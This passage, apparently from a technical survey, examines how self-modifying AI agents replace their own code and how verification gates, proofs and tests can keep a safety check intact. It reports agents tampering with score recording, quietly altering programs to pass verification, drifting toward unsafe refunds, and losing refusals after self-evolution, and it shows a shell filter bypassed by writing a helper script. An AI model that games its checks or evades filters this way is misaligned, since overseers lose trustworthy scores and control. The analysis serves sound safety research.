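Only one of Otter's Redis checks took longer than 80 seconds, and that one took just under five minutes. But Hayden and colleagues had to limit the specifications to make this possible. For example, where a specification called for any number of other requests, they allowed only one, from a selected group of commands. These checks are therefore closer to very thorough tests than to proofs.

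Thor had difficulty with complicated transformers and precise specifications. One update turned the multiset into an ordinary set, so its transformer had to remove duplicates. Thor proved that every item was still there afterward, but couldn't prove that only one copy of each remained.

Thor detected a mistake that Hayden and colleagues had made by accident in the multiset transformer, which could follow a null pointer while freeing duplicates. When they deliberately left out the Redis transformers or put simple mistakes in them, Otter caught every case.

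The fourfold slowdown comes from the update itself. A specification reached an average of 3.7 update points in one execution, and at each one the tool had to analyse the effect of updating there, including running the transformer. Hayden and colleagues expect that a tool that could summarise the transformer once, as a contract does, would be faster.

Merging reuses the specifications of the two versions but not their proofs, so the tool analyses all the code again. The invariant condition requires much less new proof, but only if somebody has already written down suitable invariants. Hayden and colleagues prefer their method to earlier work by Charlton and colleagues, which uses preconditions and postconditions, because theirs takes less manual effort.

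### Updating concurrent programs

In a concurrent program, the remaining old code includes whatever each thread has yet to do, and messages may be waiting between threads. Anderson's *Dynamic Software Update for Behavioural Properties of Concurrent Programs* gives an example with a sender and a receiver. The old sender repeatedly sends a truth value and then a number, and the old receiver reads them in that order. The new versions use only numbers. If the update happens while a truth value is still in the queue, the new receiver tries to add 3 to it and fails, even though the new sender and receiver are compatible with each other.

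Anderson's first solution is to wait until the queue is empty and both threads are at the start of their loops. The program is then in a starting state of the new version, which is in I′ by definition, so the transformer has nothing to repair. But the threads may never be in those positions at the same time, so the update may wait forever.

The second solution updates the threads separately. The sender switches when it reaches the top of its loop, and then sends messages through a new channel. The receiver keeps running the old code until the old channel is empty, then switches to the new code and channel. More generally, a thread can switch when it is at its starting point and every channel it receives on is empty. Anderson proves that this guarantees the update will take effect, but for fewer programs than the first solution can handle.

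A harness with separate threads for planning and sending could use the second method to move its test from the sender to the planner. The new planner would test messages before putting them in a new outbox, while the old sender continued to test and send the messages in the old one. This requires no data conversion, unlike the transformer that filters the outbox, and the old sender handles each old message under the rule that applied when the planner wrote it.

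For both methods, Anderson relies on session types, which describe the order and types of the messages on each channel. If the type checker accepts both the old and new programs, the theorem covers the update between them. The theorem guarantees that threads receive the types of message they expect and don't deadlock, but it wouldn't establish that a destination is on the list.

Zhang and colleagues show how an update can preserve a safety property and still stop a program from working. In their example, only one process at a time may enter a critical section, such as code that changes shared data. The old protocol checks and sets the variable `locked` in separate steps, so two processes can both find it false and enter together. The new protocol does both in one step. The update copies the value of `locked` to a new variable, and each process moves to the new protocol once it is outside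 the critical section.

Zhang and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that two updated processes can never be in the critical section together. They then used a model checker, which searches the possible states of a system automatically, and found that the updated system can deadlock. This happens, for example, if a process is in the critical section when the update copies the variable. The new variable is then true, but the process leaves through the old protocol, which clears only the old variable. The new variable stays true, so no process can ever enter through the new protocol.

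The safety proof has a gap too, because it covers only processes that have moved to the new protocol. If `locked` is false when the update copies it, a process still running the old protocol can enter using the old variable while an updated process enters using the new one. To rule this out, the invariant would also have to cover the old processes until the last of them had moved.

### Proofs about code that changes itself

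The methods so far model the swap as a single step. On the machine, instructions carry out the swap by writing other instructions into memory. Most program logics can't describe this because they assume that the code never changes.

A logic for self-modifying code treats instructions as data instead of assuming that they stay fixed. A proof about a piece of code then has to state which instructions it expects at which addresses. Separation logic, a method for reasoning about separate parts of memory independently, has a rule that a write by other code can't affect a proof that depends only on other addresses. So when the program overwrites `allowed`, a proof about `plan` remains valid if the proof doesn't mention the overwritten addresses. Anyone who then wants to call `allowed` needs a proof about its new instructions. The proof itself records the dependencies that an incremental verifier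 would track.

Researchers have automated some of this work. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser, proved correct in the proof assistant Coq, that extracts memory safety properties from machine code. The paper tests the analyser on several small self-modifying programs that earlier researchers had set as challenges.

Proofs about real patching software are at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends a platform for analysing machine code to handle programs that change parts of their own instructions. It gives a detailed proof about a toy program but only sketches how to verify a realistic hot patcher.

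### Adding code to a verified program

The compiler for CakeML, a programming language, has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) extends the language with an operation called `Eval`, which compiles and executes new source code while the program is running. Old and new code can share data and call each other.

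At each call to `Eval`, the proof maintains the invariant that the existing program is valid by itself and that the program with the new code added is also valid, as though it had all been compiled together. `Eval` only adds functions and never overwrites existing ones, so what the compiler's proof established about the old code remains true.

New code can still replace a function held in a reference, which is a variable that can hold functions. Old code that calls whatever function the reference holds will then call the new one. This is like a Lisp function cell, except that the type checker requires the new function to have the same type as the old one. CakeML's interactive prompt lets programmers replace some of its steps this way.

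CakeML's type checker rejects any program that contains `Eval`, because it can't determine what code the program will run later. Sewell and colleagues therefore proved the interactive prompt safe by hand. The prompt reads source code, runs the type checker on it, and calls `Eval` only if the type checker accepts it. They proved that any code the type checker accepts is safe to run, so the proof also covers code written later.

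In this proof, "safe" means that the code uses the language's features correctly, not that `allowed` gives the right answers. But types can guarantee more when a program restricts which code may create values of a type, as with `ApprovedDest`. The main purpose of `Eval` was to support such a program, the theorem prover Candle. In Candle, only a small kernel can create values of the type `thm`, which represents proved theorems. Users can add any functions while Candle is running, but none can produce a false theorem. Candle needs some extra run-time checks to protect the kernel's types.

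The slowdown is modest. Candle takes 98 seconds to load its standard library, calling `Eval` 4,356 times, compared with about 75 seconds for HOL Light, an established prover with a compatible library.

The effect on the compiler was larger. The compiler normally removes functions that the program never uses, but it can't do so in a program that contains `Eval`, since later code might call them. Another optimisation relied on finding the only place in the program that sets a global variable. To keep this optimisation, Sewell and colleagues had to prove that new code never writes to the variables of earlier code. Any whole-program analysis, including a harness proof that relies on "only `send` writes to the network", has this problem when more code may arrive later.

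Sewell and colleagues also list what their proof assumes. Their model of the machine leaves out the processor's instruction cache, which can hold outdated instructions after a program writes new ones. It also leaves out memory permissions, and the implementation needs an area of memory that is both writable and executable. The interactive prompt reads the compiler's saved state from a file when it starts, and the proof assumes the file hasn't changed.

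### Patches that do not exist yet

Let p = (c′, T) be a patch, and let Safe(c, p) mean that the property holds in every run of c that may switch to c′ at an update point. Program merging checks Safe(c, p) for one patch that somebody has already written, and so does Zhang and colleagues' method. Other methods rely on a theorem of this form:

for every patch p, A(p) ⇒ Safe(c, p)

Here A is a condition that a program can test when the patch arrives. A is the type check on the new code for the CakeML prompt, the session type check for Anderson's updates, and the replacement rule for a function with a contract. Shen and Bazzi's classes of change are also such conditions, with backward compatibility as the property.

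An agent that writes its own patches needs a theorem that covers all of them, because a proof about one patch doesn't cover the next. The patches don't exist yet when the developers check the harness, and the developers may not be present when the agent writes them.

The harness could merge each new patch with the running version and accept the patch only if a verification tool proves that the merged program meets the specification. Hayden and colleagues' theorem about merging would justify this because it holds for every patch. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, also requires a proof before every rewrite. However, the tool would have to produce real proofs, and Thor did so for fewer than half of the checks on small programs. The harness would have to refuse any patch that the tool can't decide, even if the patch is harmless.

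The proof is simplest if every version shares one invariant and one set of contracts, and no patch changes the format of the data. A(p) then requires only that each new function meets the existing contract for its name. Any number of patches can follow one another, since each starts from a state that satisfies the same invariant. Active calls also remain safe, because the proof of an old function relied on the contracts of the functions it calls, and the new versions meet the same contracts.

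The agent can't reorganise its own safety checks this way. It could replace `allowed` with a faster or stricter version any number of times, but it couldn't move the test from `send` to `plan`, because the new `send` would require something that the old contract didn't. The new harness would be correct, and an update at the top of the loop would be safe if the outbox was empty, but neither fact follows from the shared contracts, so that update would need a separate proof.

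## What self-modifying agents replace, and when the change takes effect

Current self-modifying agents don't prove their patches safe. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) observes that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's required proof with statistical estimates, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Whether the new code is scored before or after the agent starts relying on it depends on how the agent changes itself.

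Suppose the model in the toy harness writes a new version of `allowed`. The new code could take effect in three ways:

- The agent binds the name `allowed` to the new function inside the running process. The next call runs the new function.
- If `allowed` is a separate script that the harness runs as a command, the agent overwrites the script's file. The next command runs the new script, but the harness process itself doesn't change.
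- The agent edits the harness's source code. The new version runs only when something starts a new process from that source.

Only replacing a function inside a running program is a hot swap in the strict sense. Overwriting a script has a similar effect, because the agent continues the same task with the same history but runs the new code at its next step. Editing the source and restarting is an ordinary software update, except that the agent wrote it.

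Agents can also change without new code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving if its own experience updates anything it will reuse, including stored memories. Adding a memory doesn't change any function, so a proof about the harness remains valid, but the model may behave differently as soon as the harness includes that memory in a prompt.

### Gödel Agent patches its own functions

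Gödel Agent (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of a strict hot swap. It is a Python program that reads its own functions and variables from memory and replaces them as it runs. Its main experiments used GPT-3.5, so the scores are dated, but the mechanism is still useful to study.

The agent starts with four basic actions:

- `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code from memory.
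- `interact` tries the agent's current method on a set of tasks and returns a score.
- `self_update` installs new code written by the model, either for solving tasks or for the improvement procedure itself.
- `continue_improve` starts another round of improvement.

In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
def improve(state):
    for action in decide(state):
        state = execute(action, state)
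    return state

def execute(action, state):
    if action.name == "self_inspect":
        state.code = read_own_code()
    elif action.name == "interact":
        state.score = evaluate(state)
    elif action.name == "self_update":
        install(action.code)
    elif action.name == "continue_improve":
        state = improve(state)
    return state
```

The function `decide` asks the model for a list of actions. The main function, `improve`, is recursive because a Python function that loops forever keeps running its old body after it is replaced, as happened with `run` in the toy harness. If an action installs a new `improve`, the active call continues in the old body until it reaches `continue_improve`. Python then looks up the name `improve` and calls the new function, so the next round uses the new logic.

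This call is an update point, like the call with a module name in an Erlang loop. An Erlang process makes that call as its last step, so none of the old loop is left to run. In Python, the old call to `improve` waits for the new one to return. If the old call's list has more actions after `continue_improve`, the old loop then resumes and carries them out.

Yin and colleagues say that new logic applies from the next iteration. In the sketch above, that is true of `improve` but not of `execute`, which Python looks up again for every action. If an update replaced `execute` halfway through a list, the old `improve` would pass the remaining actions to the new `execute`. If the update had also moved a step from `execute` to `improve`, like the logging step in the vsftpd example, neither function would carry out that step for the rest of the list.

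The agent's feedback is any error messages and its score on a validation set (tasks kept separate from the final test). On MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the agent scored 64.2%, compared with 28.0% for the method it started from. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on what the agent could do, and it scored 90.6%, mainly because it had begun to call stronger models, such as GPT-4o. A safety evaluation of the original agent with GPT-3.5 would no longer have applied to the agent that was running.

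Nothing checks a patch before the agent installs it. If an action causes an error, the harness abandons the remaining actions and passes the error message to the next round. If the patch runs but works badly, the next score should show it. Both kinds of feedback arrive after the change has taken effect. In 100 trials on MGSM, performance fell temporarily in 92% and ended below its starting level in 14%. In 4%, the program terminated unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement procedure.

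An agent that adopts a bad method for doing maths can replace it again, but it can't recall a message it sent because its `allowed` function was faulty. Its maths score wouldn't show that it had sent the message.

### Live-SWE-agent writes tools during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's main loop unchanged and lets the agent write its own tools while it works on a programming problem. It builds on mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines in which the model acts only through shell commands. It adds instructions for making tools to the first prompt and, after every step, a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.

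A tool is a script that the agent saves to a file and runs with a command. One script replaces text in a file and warns the agent if that text isn't there. The standard `sed` command gives no such warning, so an agent using it may treat a failed edit as successful. Another script, which the agent wrote for a single bug in library software, displays catalogue records in a readable form.

The agent can use a tool as soon as it saves the file, and can revise the tool later in the same task. Each command starts a new process, so the harness never holds a reference to an old version. A Python script that is already running finishes with its old code, because Python compiles the whole script before running it.

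Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro solved 77.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported bugs in real software. The original mini-SWE-agent solved 74.2% with the same model. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% of 731 problems, compared with 43.6% for an agent with hand-designed tools.

Xia and colleagues also compared models on a sample of 50 problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved from 62% to 76%, but GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14%. The weaker model failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Whether a change to a harness helps or harms performance can therefore depend on the model.

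The agent runs the tools it writes without any check on them, and the benchmark grades only its final fix. The missing check matters less for some safety properties, because a script can do only what the agent could already do through shell commands. A proof that treats the model's commands as arbitrary also covers any script those commands create, just as the toy proof covers any destination that `plan` returns.

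A check on the text of each command is weaker. Suppose a harness refuses any command that contains `curl`, a program for transferring data over a network. The agent could write a script, `helper.py`, that makes the same network request as a refused `curl` command, and then run `python helper.py`. The harness would allow this because the command doesn't contain `curl`, even though the harness code hasn't changed.

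Live-SWE-agent doesn't keep its tools from one task to the next. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful ones for later, which would also preserve any security flaws in them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates changed copies

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, edits copies of an agent instead of the one that is running. It works as follows, as Zhou explains in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026):

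1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies logs of earlier attempts and edits a copy of its own source code.
3. The system runs the edited copy on coding tasks, in stages of 10, 50 and 200.
4. The copy's score then influences whether the system chooses it as a parent.

Over 80 iterations, DGM raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. A greedy version of the search reached 39.7%, because some useful changes came through low-scoring agents. Xia and colleagues put the cost of one DGM run at about $22,000.

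Later systems change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. HyperAgents lets the system edit the procedure that proposes changes, which DGM keeps fixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes the evidence an agent gets when it edits itself. DGM and HGM give it one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also give it several of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. This raised the score of an agent using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, a set of coding problems, without changing the model's weights.

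Liu and colleagues define the value of an agent a as

U(a) = E[r(a, τ)]

where τ is a task drawn at random, and r is 1 if the agent solves it and 0 if it doesn't. This formula has no term for what the agent does on the way to a solution. A copy of the toy harness whose `allowed` always returned true would score the same as the original on tasks that never involve a forbidden destination. If a forbidden website held the answers to some tasks, the unsafe copy would probably score higher, and the search would favour it.

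Zhou's own system, HSI, evolves harnesses for playing text-based games. Zhou describes these harnesses as "hot-swapped", but the replacement happens between iterations, and the games always call the harness through the same fixed interface. Each evaluation can therefore run in a single version, which avoids the main danger of a hot swap in the strict sense. HSI ranks candidate harnesses by

r = μ − 0.5 σ/√n

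where μ is the mean score over n trials and σ is the standard deviation. A harness with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30 over nine trials gets 0.55. The subtraction makes the system less likely to adopt a harness that was merely lucky. It gives no protection against a harness that scores well by doing something forbidden.

Starting a new process makes a code check easier to apply, because a proof about the new source covers the whole run. But the new process may still read data that an earlier version left behind. HSI, for example, keeps a file of lessons from previous iterations.

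Testing a copy also means running its new code. A low score can stop the system from building on the copy, but can't undo anything the copy did during the test. The first test therefore has to run where the agent can do no damage.

| System | What it replaces | When the change takes effect | Check before that moment | Strict hot swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | Python functions in its own memory | Next call to the function | None | Yes |
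| Live-SWE-agent | Tool scripts | Next command that runs the script | None | No |
| DGM, HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine | Source code of a copy | When the system runs the copy | No safety check before the first test; a benchmark score guides later use | No |
| HSI | Files of a game-playing harness | Next evaluation | Edits must stay in the permitted directory; a game score guides later use | No |

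None of these checks establishes a safety property. Theoretical work often uses the same kind of criterion. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines reliable adoption of a change c to an agent A by the condition

J(A ⊕ c) > J(A)

where A ⊕ c is the changed agent and J is the expected reward on users' tasks. There are exceptions, such as *SafeEvolve* (2026), which rejects changes that make an agent do worse on safety tests. In November 2026, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) still listed verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as a direction for future research.

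### Measuring safety before and after a change

A few studies have measured whether self-modification makes agents less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows. A workflow here is the code that determines which model calls an agent makes and how it combines the results.

For workflows, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which searches for better ones automatically. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and spent 20 iterations improving the workflow's score on ordinary coding problems. They then gave the first and last versions requests for malicious programs from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

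A code review that looked for dangerous operations would have found none in the final workflow, which asked the model for three solutions and then had it choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favour a more detailed solution, which for a malicious request was often the more dangerous one. Making three attempts may also explain part of the low refusal rate. If the model refused each attempt 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would refuse all three in only 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of cases. That is close to the measured 5.6%, although three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent.

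The memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies for later use. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it spent three rounds learning from ordinary software problems. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references only, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

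These are large changes, and neither experiment altered the weights. But comparing before and after doesn't show whether the content of the strategies caused the changes or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a similar design for web and household agents, and also keeps the model fixed. Its household agents learn from harmless tasks and are then tested on a separate set of harmful instructions.

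Memory can also change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. An evaluation at round 50 would have missed this, and a check triggered only by code changes would never have run.

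To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for instance to unpack an archive. The second called for a similar tool in a riskier setting, such as an archive whose file names pointed outside the target folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary precautions. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that wrote no tools, so it measures how often reuse is unsafe but not how much safety declined. It does show that checking a tool only when the agent creates it would miss many of the failures.

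A self-modifying agent can also damage the evaluation used to judge its changes. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to inspect published runs of several systems for edits that made results misleading, such as changes to how the system recorded a score. The model flagged at least one such edit in most iterations of DGM and HyperAgents, and some early edits persisted into the final agents. The exact frequency is uncertain because, on planted examples, the model missed about a quarter of the bad edits and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. The findings concern the integrity of scores rather than harm to users, but a score is the main check on most of these systems.

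### Choosing a runtime for a self-modifying agent

Programmers disagree about which runtime suits an agent that rewrites itself. *Runtime Self-Modification* (2026), an opinion piece on a personal blog, compares Common Lisp, Elixir (a newer language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine) and the usual practice of rebuilding and restarting a program. It favours the first two and proposes combining them, with Elixir running the infrastructure and Lisp handling the agent's reasoning and self-modification.

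The argument for Lisp is that it lets an agent modify itself deeply. A Lisp program is made of lists that another Lisp program can read and build, so an agent can work on code as structured data instead of text. The agent can compile a new function into the running system and change how the language's object system works. If a change causes an error, Lisp can pause at that point and offer ways to continue, so the agent could try a different patch without losing its work.

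The blog post suggests protecting the core of a Lisp agent with packages, Lisp's way of grouping names, to make some modules read-only. Standard packages prevent accidental name clashes, but any code can reach a package's internal names by writing two colons. Some versions of Lisp let programmers lock a package, but code running in the same process may be able to unlock it. An agent with full access to the language could therefore replace `allowed`.

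Elixir's advantage is recovery from faults. Its processes share no ordinary memory, so a faulty one can't corrupt another's data directly. Processes called supervisors watch other processes and restart any that crash. Erlang's support for loading new code lets an agent change without dropping its users' sessions. The blog post argues that these features could replace much human review, because the system could try a patch, detect a failure and go back to the previous version.

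That works for patches that crash. A version of `allowed` that returns true for every destination never crashes, so a supervisor doesn't step in. A restart doesn't bring back the old code either, because the new process normally runs the module's current, faulty version until something loads the earlier one again. Isolation is also limited, because processes have separate memory but share the loaded modules, and ordinary code in any process can load a new module for all of them. Elixir therefore protects an agent's availability better than it protects a safety property.

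The blog post mentions rebuilding and restarting only to criticize them. It calls TypeScript, the language of the agent it discusses, "a dead language at runtime" because every change needs a new build. It also argues that having a person approve each change gives only an illusion of safety if the agent can already run commands and write files. That objection is sound if the agent can write to the files from which the program starts, but not if the agent can only propose changes and a separate system builds and starts the program.

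Restarting a process from newly built code avoids the stale copies that a hot swap can leave behind, and it gives reviewers a fixed version to examine. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating a harness change like a change to safety-critical software, with a trial on a small share of the work and a way to return to the old version. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) advises developers to review evolved code before using it. Both recommendations are easier to follow when each version is a separate build.

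Restarting a Lisp program does not always remove stale code. The blog post suggests restarting from a saved image, which is a snapshot of the whole running system. The image contains every saved reference and leftover function along with the new code, so the restarted program has the same stale copies as before. To get a clean start, the programmer has to build the system from source.

Restarting also disrupts an agent less than a telephone exchange, where it may cut off calls. Much of an agent's state is a text history that it can save and read back, and a few seconds' delay matters little if each step already waits for a model. Restarting between tasks is therefore usually better for an agent that works on one task at a time. The case for Elixir is stronger when one system serves many users in long sessions, provided that something other than a supervisor checks what the new code does.

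## Checking every replacement before it is admitted

A gate is a check that every proposed replacement must pass before the harness admits it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an especially strict gate. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

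### What the Gödel machine has to prove

The machine begins with a proof searcher and a policy for dealing with the outside world. The searcher looks for a program, `switchprog`, that would rewrite the machine's code, and a proof that running it is worthwhile. The proof may use axioms about the hardware, the environment's possible responses, what earns a reward and the machine's initial code. Because the axioms describe the machine's own code, a proof can also be about the proof searcher.

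Utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life, T:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of the environment and r is the reward at each step. Before a rewrite, the machine has to prove a theorem of this form:

u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))

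The switchbit determines whether the machine runs `switchprog` at time t₁. The right-hand side is the value of continuing without the switch, which includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting.

The theorem refers to a particular time, t₁, because the machine keeps running and its state keeps changing while it searches for a proof. When the searcher finds a proof, an instruction called `check` tests whether there is still time to set the switchbit before t₁. If there is, `check` sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to `switchprog`. Otherwise, the machine doesn't switch. No other instruction can set the switchbit or hand control to `switchprog`.

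A proof may also need facts about the machine's current state. The instruction `state2theorem` first checks that reading part of the memory won't change it, then adds the contents and the time to the proof. For example, it might add that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555.

The toy harness needs the same care. Suppose someone proves at noon that a new `allowed` is safe because `approved` equals the operator's list L. If another function changes `approved` a minute later, the proof is still correct for the state at noon, but it doesn't justify installing the new `allowed` after that change.

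### Why working systems dropped the proof

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time. In a study of self-reference in language models, Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide in general whether a self-modification is an improvement. Schmidhuber argues that results of this kind concern infinite classes of programs, whereas a real machine faces a limited number of events and may find many useful proofs easy. For instance, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, the time saved over a long life clearly exceeds the time needed to install it.

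That answer works for speed but is less convincing for an agent built on a language model. To prove that a new prompt raises expected reward, the machine would need axioms for predicting how the weights respond to the prompt, what users will ask for and what websites will return. Nobody has such axioms, so developers run the new version on some tasks and measure its score.

Proving that a rewrite raises utility would not prove that it satisfies a safety property. Suppose the reward is 1 for each completed task and −10 for each message to a forbidden destination. A rewrite that completes 100 more tasks and sends five forbidden messages raises utility by 50, so the machine would choose it over no rewrite.

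The toy harness's safety proof holds for any destination `plan` returns, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. A gate can therefore require a proof that a replacement is safe and use tests to judge whether it is useful.

### How SEVerA proves an agent safe for any weights

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, built a system that divides the work in this way. A language model, the planner, writes agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a precondition Φ, a postcondition Ψ and a reward. SEVerA then looks for the program f with the highest average reward on a set of training examples, subject to the condition that

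for every input x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

The program may not call a model directly. Each call goes through a wrapper with its own contract, which samples the model's output up to five times and returns the first sample that satisfies the contract. If none does, the wrapper returns the result of a fallback, a simple function that contains no model and that Dafny has proved correct. For the toy harness, a wrapped `plan` might look like this:

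```
def plan(history):
    error = ""
    for attempt in range(5):
        dest, msg = model(history, error)
        if dest in approved:
            return dest, msg
        error = dest + " is not on the list"
    return OPERATOR, "No approved destination found"
```

If `approved` equals L and the operator's own address is in L, every destination that `plan` returns is in L, because it either passed the test or came from the fallback. The weights play no part in this argument. Banerjee and colleagues prove the general version:

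A ⇒ for every θ and every x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f_θ(x))

where A stands for the axioms about library functions and θ for the weights. Developers can therefore retrain the model without a new proof. In the toy, the operator could even switch to another model between two attempts in the same call, because the test applies to whatever comes back.

The wrapper has to evaluate its contract on every sample, so the contract can use only conditions that a program can compute, such as "the destination is on the list." It can include "the message contains nothing confidential" only if somebody supplies a function that decides whether a message does.

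SEVerA works in four stages:

1. The planner proposes wrapped model calls, each with a contract, a function that writes the prompt, and a fallback. Dafny verifies the fallbacks.
2. The planner writes an agent program that uses these calls.
3. Dafny tries to prove that the program satisfies Φ and Ψ, using only the contracts of the wrapped calls. If it fails or runs out of time, SEVerA rejects the program and gives the planner the error.
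4. If the weights are accessible, SEVerA trains them to earn more reward and to satisfy the contracts more often, which reduces the use of fallbacks.

Stage 3 is a gate. Any change to the program's code has to go through it again, but the training in stage 4 doesn't.

### What SEVerA achieved and what it trusts

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task. In the first, the agent adds annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct, and the contract forbids any other change to the program. The second, τ²-bench, consists of simulated customer-service conversations in which every tool call must follow company policy, for example on refunds. In the third, GSM-Symbolic, the agent turns mathematical word problems into formulas that must obey a grammar. Each cell below gives the success rate and then the rate of contract violations, both in per cent:

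| Benchmark | Model alone | Best existing method | SEVerA without contracts | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 / 8.1 | 86.9 / 4.0 | 84.8 / 5.1 | 97.0 / 0 |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 / 10.3 | 81.6 / 8.2 | 79.2 / 7.9 | 89.1 / 0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 11.3 / 76.3 | 42.2 / 0 | 49.4 / 10.3 | 53.6 / 0 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2 / 68.4 | 39.4 / 0 | 44.7 / 25.5 | 52.6 / 0 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 / 10.6 | 44.7 / 2.1 | – | 66.0 / 0 |

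The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the two Dafny benchmarks and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for the others. The fourth task was to recover a formula from noisy data while respecting known bounds. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems, while two existing methods broke the bounds on 31% to 63% of the problems.

The Dafny violations show why a score alone is a poor basis for admitting a replacement. Some agents made a program easier to verify by quietly altering it, and a benchmark that counted only successful verifications would have raised their scores.

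SEVerA's lack of violations follows from the theorem, so the tests mainly confirm that the implementation matches it. On τ²-bench, the best existing method, Agent-C, also had no violations, because it checks each tool call as the agent makes it. SEVerA succeeded more often there, but the airline test is small, with about 20 successes in 38 conversations against 15 for Agent-C. The contracts seem to help the planner find better programs, since SEVerA did worse on every benchmark where the researchers tried it without them.

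The fallback preserves safety but rarely completes the task. It produced the final output in 21.6% of the airline conversations, and an agent that used only the fallback would have succeeded in 5.4% of them. The wrapped `plan` has the same weakness, since sending the operator a note is safe but isn't what the user asked for.

Retraining worked as the theorem predicts on GSM-Symbolic, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0% and violations stayed at zero. The researchers also trained small neural networks for the formula problems. They couldn't retrain Claude, whose weights are not public, and found training on the long τ²-bench conversations too expensive.

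SEVerA assumes that the user's contracts and axioms are correct, and that library functions have no side effects and always finish. On τ²-bench, it also assumes that the function that decides whether a tool call follows policy is correct. If that function wrongly accepts a refund, the proof remains valid and the agent pays the refund. SEVerA also relies on the translator that turns the verified Dafny program into Python, because the Python version is what runs.

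Axioms are easy to get wrong. Under one of the paper's axioms for the power function, raising the exponent never increases the result for any real base x ≤ 1. This is false for negative numbers, since (−1)¹ is −1 and (−1)² is 1. The mistake does no harm in the paper's example program, which returns early for negative inputs. But a program that relied on the axiom for negative numbers could pass verification and still break its contract.

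### A gate that replays old cases

When nobody can write a contract for a function, a gate can test each replacement before it is admitted. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate for rules that an agent writes into its own instructions, described in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. These rules are text rather than code, but the same procedure could test a new function.

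The harness scores the agent after every turn. If the scores stall or drop, and a second set of measurements confirms a failure, the harness notifies the agent, which can then write a rule to prevent the failure from happening again. A separate program decides whether to keep the rule. It replays up to three sessions that contained the failure and up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions in which some measurements were good. Let Δ(i, j) be the change in measurement j on session i when the agent has the new rule. The gate admits the rule if

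Δ(i, target) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session i

Δ(i, j) > −0.05 for every replayed session i and every measurement j

All scores lie between 0 and 1. The first condition requires the rule to help with the problem that prompted it, and the second requires it not to do noticeable harm elsewhere.

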